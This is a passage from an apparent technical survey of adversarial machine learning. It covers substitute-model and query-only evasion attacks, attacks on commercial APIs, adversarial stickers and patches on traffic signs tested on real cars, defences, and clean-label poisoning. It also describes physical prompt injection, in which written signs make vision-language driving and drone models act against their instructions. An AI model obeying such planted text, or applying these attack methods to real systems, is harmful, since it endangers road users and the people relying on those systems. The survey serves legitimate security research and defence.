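Here $\tilde O(x)$ is the label the target gave to $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]$ is the row of the Jacobian for that label. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number in the row. Every pixel therefore becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount $\lambda$, in whichever direction changes the substitute's output for that label. The idea is to query the target where the output varies most, because the substitute can learn most about the target's boundary there.

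Each round adds one altered copy of every existing image, which doubles the set. After six rounds, 100 seeds have become $100\times2^6=6{,}400$ images. The target labels each image once, so the attack takes 6,400 queries. To reduce this number, Papernot and colleagues also tried doubling the set only three times, to 800 images, and then adding only 400 altered copies in each of the next three rounds. That takes $800+3\times400=2{,}000$ queries.

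They then designed the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had developed for attackers who can see a model's parameters:

$$x^{*}=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x c(F,x,y)\big)$$

The cost function $c$ measures how wrong the substitute $F$ is about an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x c$ shows how to change each pixel to increase that error, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. In the main experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 0.3, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

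Papernot and colleagues uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to three companies, MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which trained the target models automatically. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they targeted models in their own accounts. But they had no control over how MetaMind or Google built the models, and they didn't know what type of model Google used.

| Target | Seeds | Queries | Substitute | Error on adversarial examples | Error on ordinary images |
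|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| MetaMind | 150 test images | 9,600 | Neural network | 84.24% | 5% |
| MetaMind | 100 trackpad digits | 6,400 | Neural network | 78.72% | 5% |
| Amazon | 100 test images | 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 8% |
| Google | 100 test images | 800 | Logistic regression | 88.94% | 8% |

The substitutes were mediocre classifiers. The one that started from trackpad digits recognised only 67% of ordinary test images, yet 79% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind's model. This fits the earlier theoretical result that evading a classifier can take far fewer queries than recovering its whole decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues trained a useful substitute with more than 100,000 parameters using 2,000 label queries, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had needed over 100,000 to copy a network with about 2,000 parameters.

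However, the results depended heavily on how much the attacker changed each image. Against a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, one set of adversarial examples succeeded 22% of the time when $\varepsilon$, the size of the change, was 0.25 and 85% when it was 0.5. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.4, success ranged from 43% to 76% across nine substitute designs, although they considered the design relatively unimportant. The best substitute had the same design as the target, and the worst lacked the convolutional layers that are standard for images. Against a separate traffic sign classifier, the attack succeeded 64% to 69% of the time. In all these tests the attacker submitted image files, which is easier than altering a real road sign.

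These error rates don't measure how much the queries added. Anybody can label a handwritten digit, so an attacker could have trained a substitute on hand-labelled digits without contacting MetaMind until the attack. Papernot and colleagues argued for querying mainly because of cost, as many models need tens of thousands of labelled examples and an attacker may have no other cheap source of labels.

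In one situation, though, a substitute was more useful than the target's own parameters. Some defences flatten a model's output around its training examples, so that an attacker can no longer use the gradient to work out how to change an input. Papernot and colleagues trained one such target on slightly altered images. Of the adversarial examples they designed directly on the target, 10% succeeded, compared with 39% of those they designed on an undefended substitute. Training the target on images with larger alterations reduced the substitute's success rate to 1.3%, although this rose to 10% when the attacker made larger changes.

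### Why attacks transfer

To find out why an image designed to fool one network can also fool another with different parameters, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the two models' gradients. For each of 10,000 images, they recorded whether brightening each pixel would increase or reduce the error of the substitute and of the target. The signs matched much more often than they would by chance, especially for pixels in the part of the image that contained the digit, and they matched more often as the substitute's training went on. Models that learn the same task apparently depend on many of the same features.

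Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made this more precise. Suppose an attacker changes an input by a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that most increases the substitute's error. The target's error then increases by roughly

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of the target's gradient at that input and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. If the gradients point the same way, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the attack works as well as if the attacker had used the target itself. If they are at right angles, it is 0 and the attack does almost nothing.

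The two-feature model from earlier shows that an attack can work even with a poor copy. The model's weights are 1 and 3, and the score of the input (1, 0.2) must rise by 0.4 to change its label. If the attacker can change both features at once, the shortest change that does this has length $0.4/\sqrt{10}\approx0.126$. Suppose the attacker's copy has the weights swapped, 3 and 1. The angle between (1, 3) and (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.6, so following the copy still flips the label, but the change has length $0.126/0.6\approx0.21$, which is two-thirds longer.

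Demontis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the complexity of the substitute. The error of a very complex model can rise and fall sharply between nearby inputs, so an attacker may exploit a peculiarity that the target doesn't share. Simpler substitutes usually have smoother errors and produce attacks that transfer better. Attacks also transfer better if the attacker keeps altering the input after the substitute's answer flips, until the substitute is confidently wrong. Experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported the analysis.

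The attacker in this work never queries the target, which Demontis and colleagues considered the most realistic assumption. Instead, the attacker trains the substitute on separately collected data of the same kind. The results therefore concern $p_0$, the chance of success without mapping. In the formula, labels from the target can help by reducing $\theta$, but they can't change $\lVert g\rVert$, which is a property of the target. If ordinary data already gives a substitute with a small $\theta$, queries can't improve it much.

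### Searching with queries alone

An attacker can also search for adversarial examples using the target's outputs directly, without a substitute model. This avoids any mismatch between the substitute and the target, but each new adversarial example requires its own queries.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, needs only the labels that the target returns. To disguise a picture of a cat, the attacker starts with an image that the target doesn't classify as a cat and gradually makes it more like the cat picture. Each attempt combines a random change that keeps the image about as far from the cat picture as before with a small move towards it. If the target still doesn't classify the result as a cat, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries another. The final image looks almost exactly like the cat picture but lies just outside the range of images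 that the target classifies as cats.

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, makes better use of each label. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search and then queries many slight random variations of it. The labels show which side of the boundary each variation falls on. By averaging the variations according to their labels, the attacker estimates the gradient, and so roughly which way the boundary faces. The attacker then moves in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original image, and repeats.

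The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2020, needs the target's scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it makes the target less confident in the correct answer. The squares start large and shrink as the search continues.

Early attacks of this type could be slow. Papernot and colleagues described a method by Xu and others that evolved malicious files by generating variants and keeping those the detector scored better. It took six days to produce 500 files that evaded detection, and its inventors concluded that it required too many queries to use against a remote target. More recent work has tried to use fewer queries. *Raze to the Ground* (2023), for example, describes a query-efficient search for changes to a phishing page's HTML that get it past machine-learning detectors.

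### Dividing up a limited number of queries

Training a substitute completely before attacking may waste queries. In *AMEBA*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021) pointed out that if an attacker can send only 1,000 queries, each one used to improve the substitute leaves one fewer for submitting adversarial examples, and the attacker can't know in advance when to stop training.

They treated this as a gambling problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. One option is to label another training example, which succeeds if the substitute becomes more accurate at predicting the target's labels. The other is to submit an adversarial example, which succeeds if it fools the target. The attacker keeps a running estimate of how often each option succeeds and tends to choose the better one, but occasionally tries the other in case the odds have changed.

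They compared this with attackers who trained first and attacked afterwards, using 15 ways of dividing the queries. On a dataset of spam and legitimate email, the adaptive attacker fooled one target 395 times, compared with 245 for the best of the 15 fixed strategies. When the attacker could make larger changes, the figures were 560 and 462. On a dataset about wine, with small changes, the adaptive attacker led by only 241 to 230. The comparison favored the fixed strategies, since a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which of the 15 would do best.

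Each attempt by the adaptive attacker was somewhat less likely to succeed, but the attacker made many more attempts. That suits a spammer who wants to get as many messages through as possible and doesn't mind failures. Someone with only one chance to deliver a file might prefer to use nearly all the queries for training. Calzavara and colleagues changed the numerical features of the emails directly, without checking that anybody could write an email with those features.

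Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, faced a similar limit on queries to a live service. They copied a classifier from DatumBox, a text analysis company, which labelled text as subjective or objective and allowed 1,000 free queries a day. They trained a substitute on 1,107 tweets that DatumBox had labelled. The substitute disagreed with DatumBox on about 31% of test tweets in each class when they chose the training tweets at random. When they mostly chose tweets that the substitute classified with low confidence, the disagreement fell to about 19%.

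Shi and colleagues then used the substitute to plan a poisoning attack. Some services retrain on label corrections that users submit. An attacker who can submit only a few false corrections wants each one to be definitely wrong, so they chose tweets that the substitute classified with high confidence and reversed their labels. They reported that after they changed 10% of the labels, the retrained classifier disagreed with the original on 48% of inputs. This result is hard to interpret because they didn't explain how they retrained a commercial classifier that they didn't control. They also didn't compare their choice of tweets with a random one, so the result doesn't show that the substitute made the poison more harmful.

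### Copies of a translator and an email filter

Copying also works on models that produce text. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), Wallace, Stern and Song sent ordinary sentences to commercial translation systems and trained their own models on the systems' translations instead of human ones. Their copies came within 0.6 points of three commercial systems on BLEU, a 100-point scale of how closely a translation matches a human one.

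They then used the copies' gradients to look for inputs that would cause bad translations, and tried those inputs on the commercial systems. Some made the systems mistranslate a sentence, leave out part of it or produce vulgar text. Wallace and colleagues also tested a defence in which the translator sometimes returns a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead anyone training a copy. The defence made the copies worse and the attacks less successful, but it also slowed the service and made its translations somewhat less accurate.

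The clearest example involving a deployed security product is Proofpoint's Email Protection, which wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, where people with access to the messages could read them. The security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores and trained a copy of the classifier on them. They used the copy to find words that led to better scores, which they could then include in messages meant to get past the real filter. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2019-20634 in the public list of software vulnerabilities.

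This closely resembles the good-word attack of 2005, except that the filter supplied scores as well as a yes-or-no answer. It shows that copying was practical against a product that companies relied on. But researchers did the copying, and the vulnerability's entry describes what an attacker could achieve but reports no attacks by criminals.

### The case that real attackers use simpler means

Several security researchers doubt that criminals do much of this. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) brought together people from universities and industry to compare the research with attacks in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed the cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier, as well as entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion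 Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify any real-world attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack.

Criminals often have easier options than fooling the classifier. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of phishing messages that had passed every layer of defence at five companies before employees reported them. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could get around cloaking, in which a site shows automated scanners something different from what it shows victims. A detector can't recognise a malicious page it never receives, however good its model is. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise concluded that attackers of deployed systems have methods other than adversarial examples.

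The objection is especially strong for systems that watch network traffic for intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't normally query these systems or see their gradients. An attacker also can't change the features freely, because many depend on one another. The paper concludes that simple changes made with no queries and no knowledge of the model are the most practical attacks. If so, mapping adds little there, because few attackers could do it.

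But attackers can query a model without computing gradients, so evidence that they don't compute gradients doesn't show that they don't query. The Boundary Attack and the Square Attack work this way, as does a spammer who sends test messages to a webmail account. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a related argument about its main attack, in which the attacker uses a gradient to find promising changes to a file and then tests several to see which works best. An attacker without gradients could pick the candidates at random and otherwise proceed in the same way. The gradient mostly saves effort by picking out the parts of the file that matter.

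Victims would also rarely know whether a criminal had trained a substitute, since that work happens offline. The lack of confirmed cases should therefore lower our estimate of how common these attacks are, but perhaps not by much. The existence of easier methods is better evidence that the attacks are rare, because a criminal has little reason to train a neural network as long as cropping a logo or hiding a page from the scanner works.

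For models that interpret images as well as text, recent evidence suggests that transfer can be highly effective without first querying the target to learn how it behaves. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues used only openly available models to alter images, aiming to make commercial models describe them as showing something the attacker had chosen. They reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. At those rates, querying the target first could raise an attacker's success rate by at most ten percentage points. OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models, so these figures may not apply to its current ones.

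## From 2016: adversarial objects in the physical world

In the attacks described so far, the attacker submits a file or message. But a car or drone takes its own pictures, so an attacker who wants to fool it has to change something its camera will see, such as a road sign. The change has to survive printing and still work when the camera sees it from different distances and angles and in different light.

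### Printing and photographing an adversarial image

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when printed. They altered images to fool Inception v3, a standard image classifier whose parameters they had. They then printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the classifier on the photos. The table shows how often the classifier was right when no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by more than 16. Each row comes from a separate random sample of 102 images.

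| Attack | Unaltered images, photographed | Altered images, as files | Altered images, photographed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast gradient sign method | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class method | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The fast method takes a single step, while the other two take many tiny ones. The last of these steers the classifier towards the class it considers least likely. It was by far the best attack on image files, but lost most of its effect when the images were printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values that a camera doesn't reproduce. In separate tests, changing the brightness or contrast of the altered images did little to stop the attacks, but blur, noise and compression stopped many of them.

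Testing image files on the model can mislead an attacker about which attacks will survive being photographed. For the basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues found that photographing undid 40% of the successful attacks on randomly chosen images. It undid 60% when they selected images on which the attack had already fooled the model with at least 80% confidence.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* reports worse results for simple attacks. In this 2024 experiment with six images, printing made the standard methods ineffective, including the fast one. But when the researchers calculated the model's error from photographs of the prints, the attacks often reduced its accuracy to zero. An attacker could get this kind of feedback only by testing prints on the target or on a good imitation of it.

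### Optimising over expected transformations

An attacker can avoid printing every attempt by simulating what might happen to the image. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method "Expectation Over Transformation". It looks for the altered image $x'$ that does best on average over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

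- $T$ is the range of transformations the attacker expects, such as rotations, distances, lighting and camera noise, with a probability for each. $t$ is one transformation drawn from it.
- $t(x')$ is the altered image as the camera would see it after that transformation, and $t(x)$ is the original image seen in the same way.
- $P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))$ is the probability the model gives to $y^{*}$, the class the attacker wants.
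- The second term measures how different the altered and original images look. LAB is a way of describing colours in which the distance between two colours roughly matches the difference people perceive.
- $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker is willing to give up in effectiveness to make the change less visible.
- $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ means the average over all the transformations.

Suppose there are only two views, front and side. One pattern gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. The first pattern's average log probability is about −2.31 and the second's is −0.51, so the method selects the second. An ordinary attack designed for the front view alone would select the first.

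A real camera can produce endlessly many views, so the attacker takes a random sample of them at each step, calculates which change to the image would help most on average, makes a small change in that direction and repeats. For a solid object, $x$ is the colour pattern on its surface and $t$ includes rendering the object in three dimensions from a random viewpoint.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with patterns designed to make Inception v3 classify them as a rifle and an espresso, respectively. They took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. The model classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photos, as another wrong class in 16 and correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, as another wrong class in 31 and correctly in 10. They had full access to the model, including the gradients that the method needs. They also found that an attack covering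 a wider range of views generally needs a more visible change.

### A patch and some stickers

The attack is easier if the attacker doesn't mind people noticing the change. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the image look almost unchanged and optimised a small, colourful patch to work anywhere in a picture. They averaged over different photographs, positions and transformations, so the attacker didn't need to know the scene in advance. In their demonstration, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence when the printed patch was placed next to the banana.

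They had designed this patch on five classifiers, including the one in the demonstration. To test transfer, they designed patches on four of the models and tried them on the fifth. These patches also worked, and much better than a picture of a real toaster, but they had to be fairly large. A printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They had designed that patch without querying the app.

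Road signs were the natural next target because anyone can reach them and cars depend on them. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), the attacker can change only the sign, not the background, and must use printable colours and changes large enough for a camera to detect. Eykholt and colleagues penalised unprintable colours and used a mask to confine the changes to patches resembling graffiti. They also optimised over real photographs of signs taken under different conditions, since simulated transformations can miss physical effects. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), most physical attacks that rely on having the model still combine such a printing penalty with optimisation over transformations.

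Black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier to label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested. When the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled. Similar stickers succeeded against a second classifier in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

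However, Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves and knew all the parameters. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped the images somewhat randomly, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before classifying it, and other researchers had reported that altered stop signs didn't fool the detectors of the time. (Eykholt and colleagues later extended the attack to a detector.)

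They justified giving the attacker the model partly by arguing that someone could closely approximate it by copying the system inside a car. The copying attacks on prediction APIs made this sound plausible, but those attackers could choose any input and read the exact output, while a driver usually sees only an icon on the dashboard.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Speed limit signs designed without access to the system consistently fooled a car under real driving conditions. This success with one car did not show how many others were vulnerable.

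The most informative test is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Wang and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, two of which recognised stop signs and three of which recognised speed limits. They altered stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to stop the cars from reporting them, using three published attacks, each designed on two different substitute models. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model. They drove each car past each relevant sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

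Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on academic models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and worked in all three runs. The published transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would succeed. One of the successful attacks had a reported rate of 18.9%, while an attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

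These attacks used no queries to the cars, so the results indicate that $p_0$, the chance of success without mapping the target, is quite low. Two of the six designs worked against the vulnerable car's stop sign recognition. An attacker who picked one at random would have had a one in three chance of success, while one who had rented the same car model and tried all six would have known which to use. The full set of tests took Wang and colleagues a little over two hours per car. Querying would have added about 67 percentage points for that sign on that car, and nothing for the others, unless the attacker used the failures to design something better.

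The experiment was small, with three runs per combination in good weather, and Wang and colleagues had to recreate the attacks because the original code wasn't public. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They seem too confident in that figure, because it comes from the total sales of five brands and they tested only one model from each of four.

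### How remembering a sign changed the results

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still reported the sign. These cars appeared to store the sign's type and position until they had passed that location, however long that took.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise and store the sign. To make the car report a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, the chances of success are:

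$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time and faking one about 97%, although both attacks fool the model in half of the frames. These formulas assume that success in one frame doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real gap between the two rates is probably smaller.

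Wang and colleagues reassessed the three hiding attacks with a more detailed version of the formulas, this time assuming the attacker knew the model's parameters. The stop sign attack from Eykholt's group fooled the model in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% at a distance of 5 to 10 metres. Its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%. Another attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. The success rate of the fake-sign attack from the same paper rose to 87.6%, and to 64.2% when the attacker had only a substitute model.

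But memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed in the car park. Every attack failed on the one car that kept no signs in memory, and the one car that two attacks fooled did keep them. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and leave the others to future work.

A later test fits the prediction that fake signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove two production cars past fake signs ten times per scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed the sign the researchers wanted, such as a 5 km/h limit, in 97% of runs. An ordinary copy of a speed limit sign would presumably have worked as well, so the main advantage of an adversarial one is that people might not recognise it.

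Making a sign appear on a car's dashboard doesn't necessarily make the car drive dangerously. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail had no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included. But it also cites work in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

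### Written signs for vision-language models

Some experimental robots and vehicles decide what to do using vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Such a model can read a sign held up in front of its camera and treat the words as an instruction. This is a physical form of indirect prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't need a pattern that exploits individual pixels.

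Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, found that a sign's wording alone often isn't enough to mislead a model. In one example, a driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go ahead. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but not its wording, the model decided to drive on. Their method therefore searches over the sign's wording, colour, font, size and position for a combination that works across many images of the same kind of scene.

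The attacker in this work sees only the target's outputs and has no access to its parameters or training data. But Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the vehicle's task and the standing instructions its developers gave the model. They argue that product documentation often discloses this information, and that it can also leak. They report these results:

| System | Highest success rate |
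|---|---:|
| Drone choosing where to land, simulated | 72.8% |
| Driving model | 81.8% |
| Drone tracking an object | 95.5% |
| Real robotic vehicle | at least 87% |

Their attack was up to ten times as effective in some tests as an earlier method that has a model propose a sign once and doesn't refine it. This is some evidence that repeated querying helps, although the two methods also differ in other ways. The signs also worked about as often in new scenes as in those used to design them, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly what the vehicle's camera will see.

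*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which robots' models followed instructions written on a wall as if they were legitimate commands. Telling models to ignore all text in their surroundings would be a poor solution, because a car, for example, has to obey road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) uses the term "trust boundary confusion" for the difficulty of deciding which signs to trust when the same words may be helpful in one place and misleading in another.

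### RAND's assessment of military systems

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, considered whether an enemy could use adversarial objects to hide from military AI. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues), the US military ("Blue") searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. AI systems analyse the data, combine the detections and pass any positive results to human analysts. The enemy ("Red") tries to stop Blue from finding the asset.

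Zhang and colleagues first measured how much Red would gain from knowing Blue's model. They trained a simple classifier on small images, reaching 73% accuracy, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. When Red didn't have the classifier, it designed the attack on a substitute.

| What Red knew | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
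| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with perfect knowledge reduced Blue's accuracy by only ten percentage points more than an attacker with none. Querying Blue's model would probably have helped the attacker by less than that. On the production cars, by contrast, most attacks designed on substitutes failed. Zhang and colleagues submitted altered files to a simple model, so printing and viewpoint did not affect their attacks. They warn that the results may differ for other systems.

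They conclude overall that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Red would need to know a lot about Blue's systems and find a practical way to place the attack, and it often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide something. If Red could get into Blue's network to alter images digitally, it could do more destructive things there instead. Blue could also update its model once it discovered an attack, though how soon that happens depends partly on luck.

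These doubts seem well founded for attacks that hide objects, but RAND didn't analyse decoys. The tests on cars suggest that false detections may be easier to cause. In RAND's scenario, human analysts would check them, so a decoy wouldn't necessarily lead Blue to attack the wrong thing. Enough decoys could still use up the analysts' time or lead Blue to stop relying on the system.

### Training a model to resist small changes

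The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} l\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

For each training example $x_i$, the inner part searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that causes the greatest error. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error. Developers usually approximate the worst change with several gradient steps, which makes training much slower. The resulting model is also often less accurate on ordinary inputs.

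The model learns to resist the kind and size of change used in training, but may remain vulnerable to others. Brown and colleagues point out that a patch makes a large change to a small area, so defences against small changes may not stop it. Developers could also train on patches, but they would have to guess what sizes, positions and shapes an attacker might use.

### Guarantees from random noise

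Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack might find a change that the developers' own search missed. Randomised smoothing does give one. Instead of classifying an image once, the system classifies many copies of it, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that this answer can't change if the total change to the image is smaller than

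$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$R$ is the certified radius, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ is the same probability for the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28.

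Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The certified radius is then $0.125\times2.56=0.32$. Within it, no attack can work, however much the attacker has learned from queries. (In practice the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.)

But 0.32 is a very small distance for an image. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only about 0.0008, a fifth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A patch that covered 5% of the image and changed each value there by 0.5 would change the image by a distance of about 43, over 100 times the radius. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the image harder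 to classify. Classifying thousands of noisy copies of every frame would also be difficult in a moving car.

### Checking across time and sensors

A system can also compare what it sees at different moments. If it believes a sign after recognising it just once, signs become harder to hide but easier to fake. In the earlier example, where an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the model at each of five moments, the chance of faking a sign is 97% and the chance of hiding one is 3%. If the car had to recognise a sign at three or more of the five moments, both chances would be 50%. Developers have to decide which error is worse, and the answer may differ between a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

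Different types of sensor can also check one another. A pattern that hides a vehicle from a camera may not affect its radar reflection, and RAND's report recommends combining sensors partly for this reason. Combining sensors is less useful for road signs, because radar can detect a sign but can't read it. A map could show that a speed limit is implausible, but it would be out of date where there are roadworks. For 12 of the 13 car brands that offered sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the feature used anything except the camera. A second sensor also wouldn't expose a misleading written instruction, because the sign carrying it is physically there.

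People and automatic safety systems may still prevent an accident after the model has made a mistake. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated both and found that timely intervention was important for preventing accidents, but that interventions could conflict, so adding more doesn't necessarily make a car safer.

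## From 2018: poison designed on a substitute model

An attacker who can't put an adversarial patch in front of a model's camera may still be able to alter the model's training data. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues calculated poison for support vector machines, but they assumed the attacker could give an image any label. From 2018, researchers designed correctly labeled images that poison neural networks, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. Designing these "clean-label" attacks takes calculations inside a neural network, which an attacker who doesn't have the victim's network must do on a substitute.

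### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who wants a model to misclassify one particular image, the target $t$. Suppose the target is a photo of a fish and the attacker wants the model to classify it as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photo of a dog, the base $b$, and alters it slightly to make the poisoned image $p$:

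$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert_2^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network computes from image $x$ and passes to its last layer, which converts them into a class. The first term draws these internal features of the poisoned image towards those of the fish. The second keeps the image's pixels close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Both are possible at once because a change to the pixels that people barely notice can move the internal features a long way, which is also why adversarial examples exist.

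A person labeling the poisoned image sees a dog and labels it "dog". The developer then retrains the last layer, which separates the classes with a boundary in the space of internal features. For the model to classify the poisoned image correctly, the boundary has to move until that image is on the dog side. The fish image is at almost the same point, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

With only two internal features, for example, the fish might be at (2, 5) and the poisoned dog at (2.1, 4.9). To classify both correctly, the boundary would have to pass through the gap of about 0.14 between them. Nothing in training pushes it there, because the fish isn't in the training data.

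Shafahi and colleagues tried this on Inception v3, retraining only the last layer to tell dogs from fish. They repeated the attack for 1,099 targets, each time adding one poisoned image to 1,800 ordinary ones. It succeeded every time, and the model's overall accuracy of 99.5% fell by only 0.2% on average. This case was easy for the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than there were training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

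A single poisoned image failed when every layer of a smaller network was retrained. Retraining adjusted the early layers until the poisoned image's internal features matched its label, while the target's features stayed the same. A stronger version of the attack used 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned images showed dogs.

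The attacker in these experiments knows the network's parameters but not its training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider this reasonable because many developers start from a public network. In that case the attacker can download the same network, and needs queries mainly to find out which one the developer used. If the developer's network is private, the attacker has to use a substitute with different internal features, and an image that collides with the target in the substitute may not collide with it in the developer's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) tries to overcome this by designing the poison on several networks at once.

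### Gradient matching

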